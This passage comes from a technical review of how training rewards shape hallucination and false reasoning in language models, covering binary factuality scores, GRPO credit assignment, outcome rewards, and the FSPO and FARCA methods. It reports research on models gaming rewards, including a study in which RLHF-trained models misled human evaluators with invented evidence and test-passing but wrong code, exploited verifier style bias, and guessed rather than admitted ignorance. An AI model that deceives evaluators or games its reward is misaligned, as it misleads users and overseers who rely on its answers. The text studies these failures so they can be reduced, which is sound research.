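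The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims the evidence does not support. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model gets wrong. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates the response above a reference response, with a correction for length.

| Training reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
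|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| General quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary, no contradiction found | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

GRPO spread the reward equally in all three runs, so the gap of 25 to 28 points in long answers between the quality rating and the two factual rewards comes from what the scores measured. The smaller model showed the same order, going from 66.2% before training to 68.1% with the quality rating, 46.9% with the share of claims and 37.7% with the binary score. Testing whether finer credit would also help requires an experiment that varies the spread, such as the comparison of whole-response and token-level rewards in the work on the BALTO method.

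One example suggests why the quality rating failed to help. The researchers scored two responses to the same prompt, one of which contained a factual error. Correcting the error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail. Under such a reward, a wrong date in a thorough answer comes close to being an incidental false claim, and it can be reinforced along with the detail that raises the score.

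The training method also mattered. When the researchers used VeriScore to choose preferred responses for DPO, the rate for long answers fell only to 53.4%, and fine-tuning on high-scoring responses left it at 60.9%. They attribute this to the fixed datasets, which they had collected once from the starting model and which still contained errors. Checking facts therefore lowered the rate much more when the checks were applied to fresh rollouts.

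On biographies, the model trained with the binary score made 13.6 claims per response, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while false or unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. The model had mostly learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong.

It did something similar with short questions, where the binary reward is 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the larger model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

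### Why an all-or-nothing score works

If a response makes ten claims, each independently true with probability 0.9, all ten are true with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This is also the expected binary reward if the verifier catches every error. We can treat any one of the claims as a single choice between a true version and a false one. If the model picks the false version, the reward is 0. If it picks the true one, the other nine claims still have to be true, which happens with probability $0.9^9$, or about 39%.

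The false version therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.35, and the true version raises it by 0.04. Multiplying each effect by how often that version occurs gives the average change in its logit per sample, before scaling by the learning rate. The false version's logit falls by 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035, and the true version's logit rises by the same amount.

This reward still gives every claim in a response the same credit, but a single false claim that the verifier can catch makes the response lose its whole score. About 65% of responses contain at least one false claim, and the update then discourages their true claims as well. However, true claims appear in passing responses 39% of the time and false claims never do, so the update still favors true claims when averaged over many responses.

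This arithmetic doesn't explain why the binary score did better than the share of supported claims, because by this calculation the share gives a slightly stronger signal. With the share, one false claim out of ten lowers the reward by only 0.1, but the reward is much less noisy. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the push against the false version is on average about 0.095 with the share and 0.073 with the binary score.

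The more likely explanation is that scoring the share of true claims also rewards padding. A response with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9. Adding ten true but trivial claims raises its score to 0.95, while the binary score stays at 0 until the false claim is removed. The researchers found that models trained on VeriScore drifted towards irrelevant facts and safe generalities. That fits the drop in AlpacaEval win rate from 54.7% to 42.2%, which happened even though they stopped this training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage.

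They also tried three intermediate rewards: a version of VeriScore that gives 1 above a threshold of 0.5 and 0 below it, the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier that produced the binary score. Each made the responses less useful or encouraged the model to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain writing styles. The researchers conclude that the score has to be binary and based on the response as a whole. But the threshold version is weak evidence for this, because it gives the full reward even when almost half of a response's claims lack support.

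An all-or-nothing score works poorly for long answers because few of them contain only true claims. The chance that every claim is true falls from 35% with ten claims to 4% with 30 and 0.5% with 50. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt. All eight would fail 71% of the time at 30 claims and 96% of the time at 50, and when they all fail, GRPO has nothing to learn from. The share of supported claims would still distinguish a response with two errors from one with five, so it should work better for long answers.

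The actual verifier passes more responses than this calculation assumes, because it misses errors that the retrieved passages don't cover. This is probably part of why training worked on models that started with so many unsupported claims. It also means some false claims are still incidental under the binary score, particularly those about obscure subjects with little to retrieve.

### What keeps the model from saying nothing

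Adding a claim to a response never raises its binary score. Removing a claim that is 50% likely to be true doubles the chance of passing, whereas removing one that is 99% likely to be true raises it by about 1%. This favours removing doubtful claims first, which matches the result on biographies. But removing near-certain claims doesn't lower the score either, and a response with no claims always passes. On short questions, saying "I don't know" always scores 1, while an answer that is 95% likely to be right scores 0.95 on average.

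What counteracts this is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what the two forces produce together. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a binary reward, every response that passes gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so the relative probabilities of passing responses don't change. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the starting model restricted to responses that pass. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a similar result to explain that the binary reward did little damage to other skills because it makes responses with errors less likely without changing the distribution of error-free responses.

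Even this ideal policy writes shorter answers. Suppose the starting model makes 5 claims in half its responses and 20 in the other half, and each claim is again true with probability 0.9. The short responses pass 59% of the time and the long ones 12% of the time, so once the failures are removed, 83% of the responses are short. This happens because long responses are error-free less often, even though the relative probabilities of any two error-free responses haven't changed.

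Without a penalty, there is no single best policy. As Dymetman points out, a model that always gives the same short, safe answer gets the same perfect score as one that keeps the full variety of correct answers. The 2025 runs came close to this outcome with $\beta$ at 0.001, producing short, uninformative responses and a lower AlpacaEval win rate. With $\beta$ at 0.003, the responses stayed informative.

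The formula for the ideal policy doesn't explain that difference, because at both settings the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is so large that failing responses should almost disappear and passing ones should keep their relative proportions. Dymetman's proposed explanation is that a real model can only approximate the ideal policy. In a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid, one candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and close to the ideal. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When $\beta$ is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores better overall, because the extra five percentage points of validity outweigh the loss of variety. A short answer that hardly ever fails has the same advantage over a varied set of answers that occasionally fail. The toy case shows that this can happen, but nobody has confirmed that it happened in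 the Qwen3 runs.

### How well the gains hold up elsewhere

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with each of the two factual rewards as baselines for their own method. They evaluated responses on both precision and the number of supported claims. A response with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported, scores $2S/(T+K)$ when $S$ is no greater than $K$, the expected number of supported claims. Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the share-of-claims reward and to 68.1 with the binary reward. Qwen3-8B's average barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 and 65.8, respectively.

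The flat result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the large improvement the same model showed earlier. The difference in measures doesn't seem enough to explain the discrepancy. If 20 supported claims are expected in a biography, the averages in the 2025 paper would correspond to a rise from about 0.35 to 0.51. Luo and colleagues found 39.9 out of 100 before training and about 40.0 after it. Differences in the prompts, the settings or the effort put into tuning a baseline may explain the discrepancy. The two rewards produced scores within 0.7 points of each other in all four models that Luo and colleagues trained with both, so their results give no reason to prefer the binary score for factual accuracy.

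In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five published methods and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained the same Llama model with each method, none gave a substantial improvement over the original model. One of the five, FactGRPO, uses a reward based on the share of supported claims. Its main term is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. This term rises as a response makes more claims, even when precision stays the same. For example, 9 supported claims out of 10 score 0.82, and 18 out of 20 score 0.86.

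This reward went up with the number of claims that were true but had nothing to do with the prompt, so it rewarded padding. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies that the FactGRPO model wrote, compared with 36% to 46% for the other methods that produced long answers, so in this run the model doesn't seem to have learned to pad more than the others. The run was only a tenth as long as the published one, and Amatya and colleagues did not test the binary score.

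Their audit of VeriScore points to another problem with rewarding the share of supported claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Such a reward therefore discourages many claims that are true but hard to find evidence for. The binary verifier tends to make the opposite mistake, accepting false claims that its passages don't contradict.

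### When the reward favours convincing errors

A reward can check correctness and still encourage false claims. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then earns 0.2 on average and an admission of ignorance earns nothing, so training favours guessing, even though four guesses out of five are wrong. Training still makes each wrong answer less likely relative to the right one, but it also makes the model more likely to answer than to admit ignorance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* calls the resulting models "good test-takers" rather than "honest communicators". The binary factual score avoids this problem by giving the full reward when a model admits uncertainty.

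The problem is worse if the judge cannot tell which answers are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. They trained it with PPO, using either a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, a model wrote programs and got a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated the brief checks people make.

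They then hired 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes each. The evaluators approved more of the responses the model gave after training, but those responses were hardly more often correct. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong responses that evaluators accepted |
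|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The question-answering model also invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its invented evidence fitted its argument better, and in one case an evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

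Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for correctness, and asked people to judge the responses to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and evaluators were misled far less often than after the original training. The reward was still a single number for the whole response, so the improvement came from what it checked. The reward did not make the arguments reliable. For the question-answering task, it depended only on the chosen answer, and evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

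Other researchers later examined the code and concluded that bugs had caused much of the effect. In the question-answering task, the program had cut the passages down to about 480 tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 89% lacked enough information to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can do little except guess and argue well. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

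They first used the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and improved the prompts. This time, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too.

Their results isolate the cause less clearly than their conclusion suggests. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the prompts must also have contributed. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or test the task-specific reward model. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but said they would be somewhat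 surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defended the limits on information as part of the design. They argued that people with a few minutes can't check a long article, and that a reward model without the passage imitates that weakness. They added that common training software also shortens its inputs, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor directly rewarded deception. The critics object that the original paper presented the setup as standard RLHF and did not mention these restrictions.

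The dispute leaves open how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The question-answering experiments on the QuALITY dataset are weak evidence on that point, since few developers would deliberately withhold from the judge the text that a question is about. They are better evidence about what happens when a judge can't check the claims that influence its score. If an invented quotation raises that score, the quotation itself earns reward, like the final 7 in the Sudoku grids, so assigning credit more finely would not discourage it.

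### Style and honesty in preference training

Invented evidence is an extreme case, but a reward can also favour good presentation and depend little on whether the response is true. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that researchers can often match to recognisable concepts. They froze the model and trained a small adapter that could only turn these features up or down. The adapter learned from pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses through SimPO, a training method related to DPO.

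An automated classifier sorted the features into groups, including one for style, such as lists, punctuation and formatting, and one for honesty, safety and ethics. In the smaller model, the adapter increased the style group's share of active features by 155% and reduced the honesty, safety and ethics group's share by 44%. In the larger model, the style share rose by 256% and the honesty, safety and ethics share fell by 54%.

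To find out which features the adapter relied on, the researchers switched off its control over one group at a time and measured how much its loss on the preference data rose. In the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without control of the style features, but only to 2.63 without control of the honesty, safety and ethics features. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much in the smaller model and about 6 times as much in the larger one.

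They also trained new adapters that had no access to style features. With these adapters, the smaller model scored 60.1 instead of 56.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the larger model scored 62.8 instead of 62.1. The larger model's gain is too small to mean much.

The adapter is an imperfect stand-in for normal training. It acted on a single layer, and the models it steered wrote so badly that the larger one's AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 34.7% to 0.2%. The classifier agreed only moderately with human labels, and its honesty category also included safety and ethics. When Ferrao and colleagues trained the whole 2-billion-parameter model on the same preferences, its TruthfulQA score rose from 55.8 to 61.4. A preference signal that depends heavily on style therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful. The public SimPO-trained version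 of the larger model scored 59.4, slightly below the original's 61.0.

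## What happens to false reasoning steps when only the final answer is rewarded?

Developers train reasoning models largely with outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, so a solution can earn the reward despite a false step. This is common when a question offers only a few possible answers. In mathematics, estimates of the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a false step range from almost none to 40%. Training with outcome rewards has both raised and lowered scores on truthfulness tests, depending on the training questions, so its overall effect on truthfulness is harder to establish.

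### How a right answer can follow from a false step

The simplest way for a false reasoning step to be rewarded is a lucky guess. *ContextRL* (2026), a paper on training models that read images, gives a physics example with two pairs of magnets. The model treats the first pair as attracting each other, although the picture shows two south poles facing, and still picks the right option.

A false statement may also be irrelevant to the answer. A model asked which element Marie Curie named after her native country may incorrectly say that she died in 1936 and then correctly answer polonium.

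Errors can also cancel, so two wrong steps can lead to a right answer. Suppose a model has to find the new price of an 80-euro item after a 15% increase. It calculates 15% of 80 as 14 instead of 12, then adds 80 and 14 and writes 92, which is the correct price.

All three solutions get the full outcome reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, points out that the verifier worked as intended if the designer wanted only a correct answer, but accepted responses it should have rejected if the designer also wanted valid reasoning.

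On average, training makes a step's own tokens more likely only if the step raises the chance of reaching the right answer. The remark about 1936 doesn't affect that chance, so on average training makes it neither more nor less likely. The false analysis of the magnets lowers the chance, assuming that a sound analysis leads to the right option more often. Training therefore discourages the false analysis on average, even though each lucky guess reinforces it.

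In the example with cancelling errors, the reward can reinforce a false statement. The first error usually leads to a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely. But once the model has written 14, the correct sum of 94 leads to a wrong answer and the false sum of 92 leads to the right one. If the model writes 92 at that point 1% of the time, and every other sum leads to a wrong answer, the logit for 92 gains 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, per sample before scaling by the learning rate. The same could happen when a model has memorised an answer and adjusts its last steps to match.

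### How often it happens

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) studied this question at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each of ten trained models, people checked the steps of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

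One model learned by imitating the human-written solutions in the dataset. Another started with only five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the process. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. It makes every token of a solution with the right final answer more likely and ignores the other solutions. A third model learned first by imitation and then by outcome training. At test time, each model gave the most common answer among 96 attempts.

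| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward, starting from five examples | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 20.2% | 12.1% |

In one problem the second model solved, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day. It then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still gives the correct total of 12 for two days.

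The gap between 11.4% and 19.8% may not show that outcome rewards encourage bad reasoning, because the two models had different starting points. Uesato and colleagues did not measure the trace errors of the five-example model before outcome training, so the gap may reflect errors that imitation removed. Adding outcome training to the imitation model is a cleaner comparison, and it raised the rate by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The raters also disagreed so often that the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

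They also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Apparently it was easier to learn to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. When they trained the five-example model to maximise the reward model's score instead of rewarding it through the direct answer check, the trace error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. The reward model picked the final solution in both cases. Their best model trained on human step labels, an early use of process reward models, had a trace error rate of 3.8%.

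Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, bad behaviour may improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) found higher rates on harder problems. The paper calls a solution a "flawed positive" if its answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. Another model, Qwen3-32B, acted as judge and flagged 20 to 40% of three models' solutions with correct answers on a set of competition-style problems. In a separate test, the judge caught 91% of flawed solutions, and 85% of those it flagged were really flawed, so the estimate is probably about right. But the category includes guessed answers and skipped steps, which need not involve a false statement.

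Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward. The model solved more problems, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. This fits Dymetman's result that a binary reward raises the probability of all passing responses by the same factor. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and the flawed share stays at 30%, flawed solutions with the right answer grow from 12% to 18% of all attempts, and sound ones grow from 28% to 42%. Training makes these flawed solutions more common but doesn't favour them over sound ones. Dymetman's result applies to each problem separately, however, and flawed solutions were most common on problems the model rarely solved. The average may therefore have stayed constant because reasoning improved on familiar problems while newly solved problems added more flawed solutions.

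When Ding and colleagues penalised flawed solutions as heavily as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose more slowly at first but ended up higher. They concluded that flawed solutions help a model that can't yet produce sound ones. Their method, FAPO, therefore gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed one 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which here is the share of sound solutions minus the share of wrong answers. A flawed solution therefore gets a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

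In a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO reduced the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning from 15.5% with ordinary outcome training to 7.1% on AIME 2024, and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose by about four points on each. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the flawed share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. The researchers also checked 20 correct answers per test by hand. With ordinary training, 10 of the 20 had flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, compared with four on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025.

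In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 but common when models compared two responses to a prompt, wrote a critique and chose the better one. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters.

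They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half use flawed reasoning. If flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 2% of the time, as it might on an open-ended problem, it accounts for about 2% of right answers. If there are two options and flawed reasoning picks the right one half the time, it accounts for 36%, and the average push against it falls from 0.22 to 0.10 per sample.

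The figures of 26 to 44% overstate how often the models wrote something false. Wang and colleagues called a critique flawed if it did not match the main points of a human critique, so a true but trivial objection also counted as flawed. Some critiques did contain factual errors. In one, the model chose the better of two accounts of the French Revolution but called both factually correct, although a human reviewer had found historical errors in the worse one.

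They also trained two 7-billion-parameter judges, one rewarded only for making the right choice and one also rewarded for matching human critiques. The first judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for the second, and relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". It also chose correctly less often on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (71.3% compared with 73.8%).

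The two estimates for mathematics are hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues used harder problems and counted skipped steps as flaws, while Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each solution with a reference. The difference in problem difficulty or in judging method could explain much of the gap, but nobody has run both judges on the same solutions.

### Do models trained to reason make more false claims?

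Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that outcome rewards make models hallucinate more. They compared six pairs of models, each with one ordinary model and one trained to reason at length. The tests were TruthfulQA, a Chinese counterpart called HalluQA, and the question-answering part of HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a true and a false answer. The models trained to reason did worse on all three. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.7%, and a reasoning model of the same size 6.9%.

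This comparison is weaker evidence about outcome rewards than it seems. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was distilled, which means DeepSeek fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate about 800,000 of R1's responses. These models were not trained directly with outcome rewards, and they had some of the lowest scores. The reasoning models in the other two pairs, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, were trained with reinforcement learning, but their developers may have changed other parts of the training as well as the reward.

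Some of the scores also seem to measure something other than truthfulness. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.6% on the HaluEval questions, where random choice would score 50%. Many of its responses probably didn't contain a usable answer, because a model would have to be very good at telling which answer was true to choose the false one almost 90% of the time.

Li and Ng inspected 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not. The most common cause of R1's wrong answers was an error in the reasoning, followed by correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. In some other cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it. Li and Ng suggest that outcome rewards caused these errors because they ignore the intermediate steps.

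However, all 200 cases ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome reward penalises along with the steps that led to it. The inspection shows that reasoning errors cause wrong answers, but it can't show that training reinforced false steps in responses with right answers. Li and Ng also chose only questions on which R1 did worse than V3, so the sample provides no evidence about errors that reasoning prevented.

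Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked at wrong answers from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They located the false step and asked the model about the same fact separately. The model answered correctly in nearly 70% of cases, which suggests that most of these errors don't come from missing knowledge. Other rollouts should therefore often state the fact correctly, and an outcome reward can favour those rollouts if the fact matters to the answer.

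Li and Ng also give three theoretical reasons why outcome rewards might cause hallucinations. One is that training becomes unstable when right answers are rare. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a probability $p$ of success, they show that the variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and they describe this as extremely high when $p$ is small. In fact it is highest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. What increases is the noise relative to the average update. Since the average is proportional to $p$, the ratio of the standard deviation to the average is

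$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at a success rate of 1%. Rare successes do make learning noisy, but the noise favours false statements no more than true ones.

Li and Ng next argue that a model has to keep its output varied to find right answers, and that varied output contains more hallucinations. Their proof assumes that the model keeps a minimum probability on every unexplored answer, but an outcome reward doesn't require this. The reward is highest when the model always gives the right answer, with no variety. Li and Ng also correctly point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward and so has nothing to learn from. This explains why training may fail to remove an error, but not why it would introduce one.

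### Reversing the credit for false sentences

Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), doesn't depend on this theory. They trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, each with passages from Wikipedia. For the knowledge questions, a verifier compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passages. It returns $f = 1$ if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The response's reward is 1 or 0 for the answer plus the average of these scores, and GRPO turns it into an advantage $A$ as usual. FSPO then gives the tokens of each sentence the advantage

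$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} f\,|A| & \text{if } f = 1 \text{ or } f = -1, \\ A & \text{if } f = 0. \end{cases}$$

If a response has an advantage of +0.3 but one of its sentences gives a year for Marie Curie's death that the passages show is wrong, that sentence gets −0.3. In a response with an advantage of −0.3, false sentences keep that value and supported sentences get +0.3.

With an outcome reward, the average push on statements that don't affect the answer is zero, but with FSPO contradicted sentences lose credit and supported ones gain it, whether or not the answer is right. In principle, this solves the problem of incidental false claims wherever the verifier has the relevant evidence. It also rewards repeating supported facts that have nothing to do with the question. Li and Ng found no sign of such padding in response length, which was similar under FSPO and ordinary GRPO.

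After FSPO training, Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 and its HaluEval score from 48.0 to 83.0. Much of this gain could come simply from training on knowledge questions, so Li and Ng also trained the model on the same questions with ordinary GRPO, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with the sentence scores added to the reward but without the reversal. FSPO outperformed both versions on HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training.

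Other groups have had less success with the method. Hu and colleagues trained three models with FSPO and with answer-only GRPO on mathematics and knowledge questions. On three tests of factual accuracy, FSPO scored higher in six of the nine comparisons and lower in the other three. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 49.1 on TruthfulQA with FSPO and 54.5 with answer-only training.

### From sentences to single facts

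A sentence can contain both true and false facts, but FSPO gives every token in the sentence the same credit. *FARCA* (Fact-Aligned Reliability-Aware Credit Assignment; Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to correct this and to allow for mistakes by the verifier.

For each sentence with checkable content, GPT-4o lists the separate facts and marks the words that express each one. Its instructions give the example "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer," which contains three facts. The words for the last two are just "physicist" and "writer". The software then matches the marked words to tokens, which worked for 98.3% of the facts during training. Each fact gets a score $r$ from −1 to 1 according to how well the evidence supports it.

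To estimate how far to trust the score, FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the verifier may have relied on something other than the evidence, such as how plausible the claim sounds. With $\Delta$ for the size of the change, the weight on the score is

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and 0.16 is the median change on a sample of the training data. Xie and colleagues compared this estimate with human judgements for three verifiers. All three were more accurate when removing the key evidence changed the score more.

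The tokens that express a fact then get the advantage

$$\bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Tokens that belong to several facts get the average across those facts, and tokens that belong to none keep the response's advantage $A$. Suppose the response about Curie has an advantage of +0.3, and the verifier gives "chemist" a score of 0.9 and "writer" a score of −0.9, both with a weight of 0.8. The tokens for "chemist" then get an advantage of about +0.28, and those for "writer" get about −0.16. With a weight of 0.4, "writer" would get about +0.07, so training would still reinforce it, but less than with the original +0.3.

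The formula can reverse the credit only if $w$ is above 0.5, so removing the evidence must change the score by more than 0.16. About 36% of facts met this condition during training, and 10.7% of the marked spans had their credit reversed. For almost all the other spans, the credit kept its direction but often changed in size. The 10.7% includes reversals in both directions, so it is not the share of false claims that lost their reward.

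The reliability estimate may also work less well for false facts than for true ones. If a passage supports a fact, removing the key sentence should lower the verifier's score sharply. But removing a contradiction leaves the fact unsupported, and a verifier that gives low scores to both contradicted and unsupported facts would hardly change its score. FARCA would then treat a correct verdict as unreliable. If the score doesn't change, the weight is 0.31, and a false fact with a score of −1 keeps 38% of a positive advantage. Xie and colleagues don't report the weights for true and false facts separately.

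Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two ways, using the same facts, scores and weights. The model averaged 24.40 on four hallucination tests when every token in a sentence got the average advantage of the sentence's facts, and 25.36 when each fact's tokens got their own advantage. This is a fairly direct test of whether finer credit helps, because both versions used the same information about truth. Finer credit scored higher on all four tests, but the gains were small, at about seven of 817 questions on TruthfulQA and about eight of 450 on HalluQA. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs.

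### The same reward with different questions

The baselines in the same experiment show a much larger effect. Two of them used ordinary GRPO and rewarded only the final answer and the correct format, without checking facts in the reasoning. One trained on about 8,500 mathematics problems, and the other on the same problems plus 2,000 knowledge questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | Average |
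|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.41 | 16.44 | 1.33 | 23.56 | 17.9 |
| Answers only, mathematics | 18.12 | 9.56 | 0.79 | 10.22 | 9.7 |
| Answers only, mathematics and knowledge | 42.59 | 22.67 | 2.52 | 25.05 | 23.2 |
| FSPO | 35.49 | 19.33 | 1.60 | 23.74 | 20.0 |
| FARCA, credit by sentence | 44.52 | 23.94 | 3.23 | 25.90 | 24.4 |
| FARCA, credit by fact | 45.41 | 25.78 | 3.56 | 26.67 | 25.4 |

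Training on mathematics alone cut the TruthfulQA score from 30.41 to 18.12, while adding knowledge questions raised it to 42.59. FARCA's fact-checking and finer credit added only about three more points. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 22.93 before training, 14.20 after training on mathematics alone and 35.62 after training on both kinds of question. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, rewarding only the final answer on both kinds of question also raised the scores of all three models on all three factual tests.

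These results contradict the general claim that outcome rewards make models less truthful. With the same reward and equal credit, the effect depended on the training questions, probably because the answer to a knowledge question depends on facts. If a question asks where the director of a film was born, a model that names the wrong director will usually give the wrong birthplace and lose the reward. The outcome reward therefore penalizes some factual errors in the reasoning. It still doesn't discourage false remarks that have no effect on the answer, and it does little to discourage bad reasoning when the model has a good chance of guessing right.

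The loss after mathematics training probably came indirectly, through parameters that the model also uses to answer factual questions. For example, the model may have learned to guess instead of admitting ignorance. Solutions to mathematics problems rarely mention the kind of facts that TruthfulQA asks about, so training can't have directly reinforced many false claims of that kind.

Part of the change may also have little to do with truthfulness. All the HaluEval scores in the table are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so many responses probably failed to give a usable answer. Training on mathematics may have made such failures more common, and practice with knowledge questions may have reduced them. The second baseline also had more training data.

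The four tests assess only the model's answers, so a model could improve on all of them and still make false statements in the reasoning that leads to correct answers. Li and Ng did score the reasoning itself, and found it better supported by the evidence under FSPO than under answer-only GRPO.

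## Do rewards for each reasoning step solve the problem?

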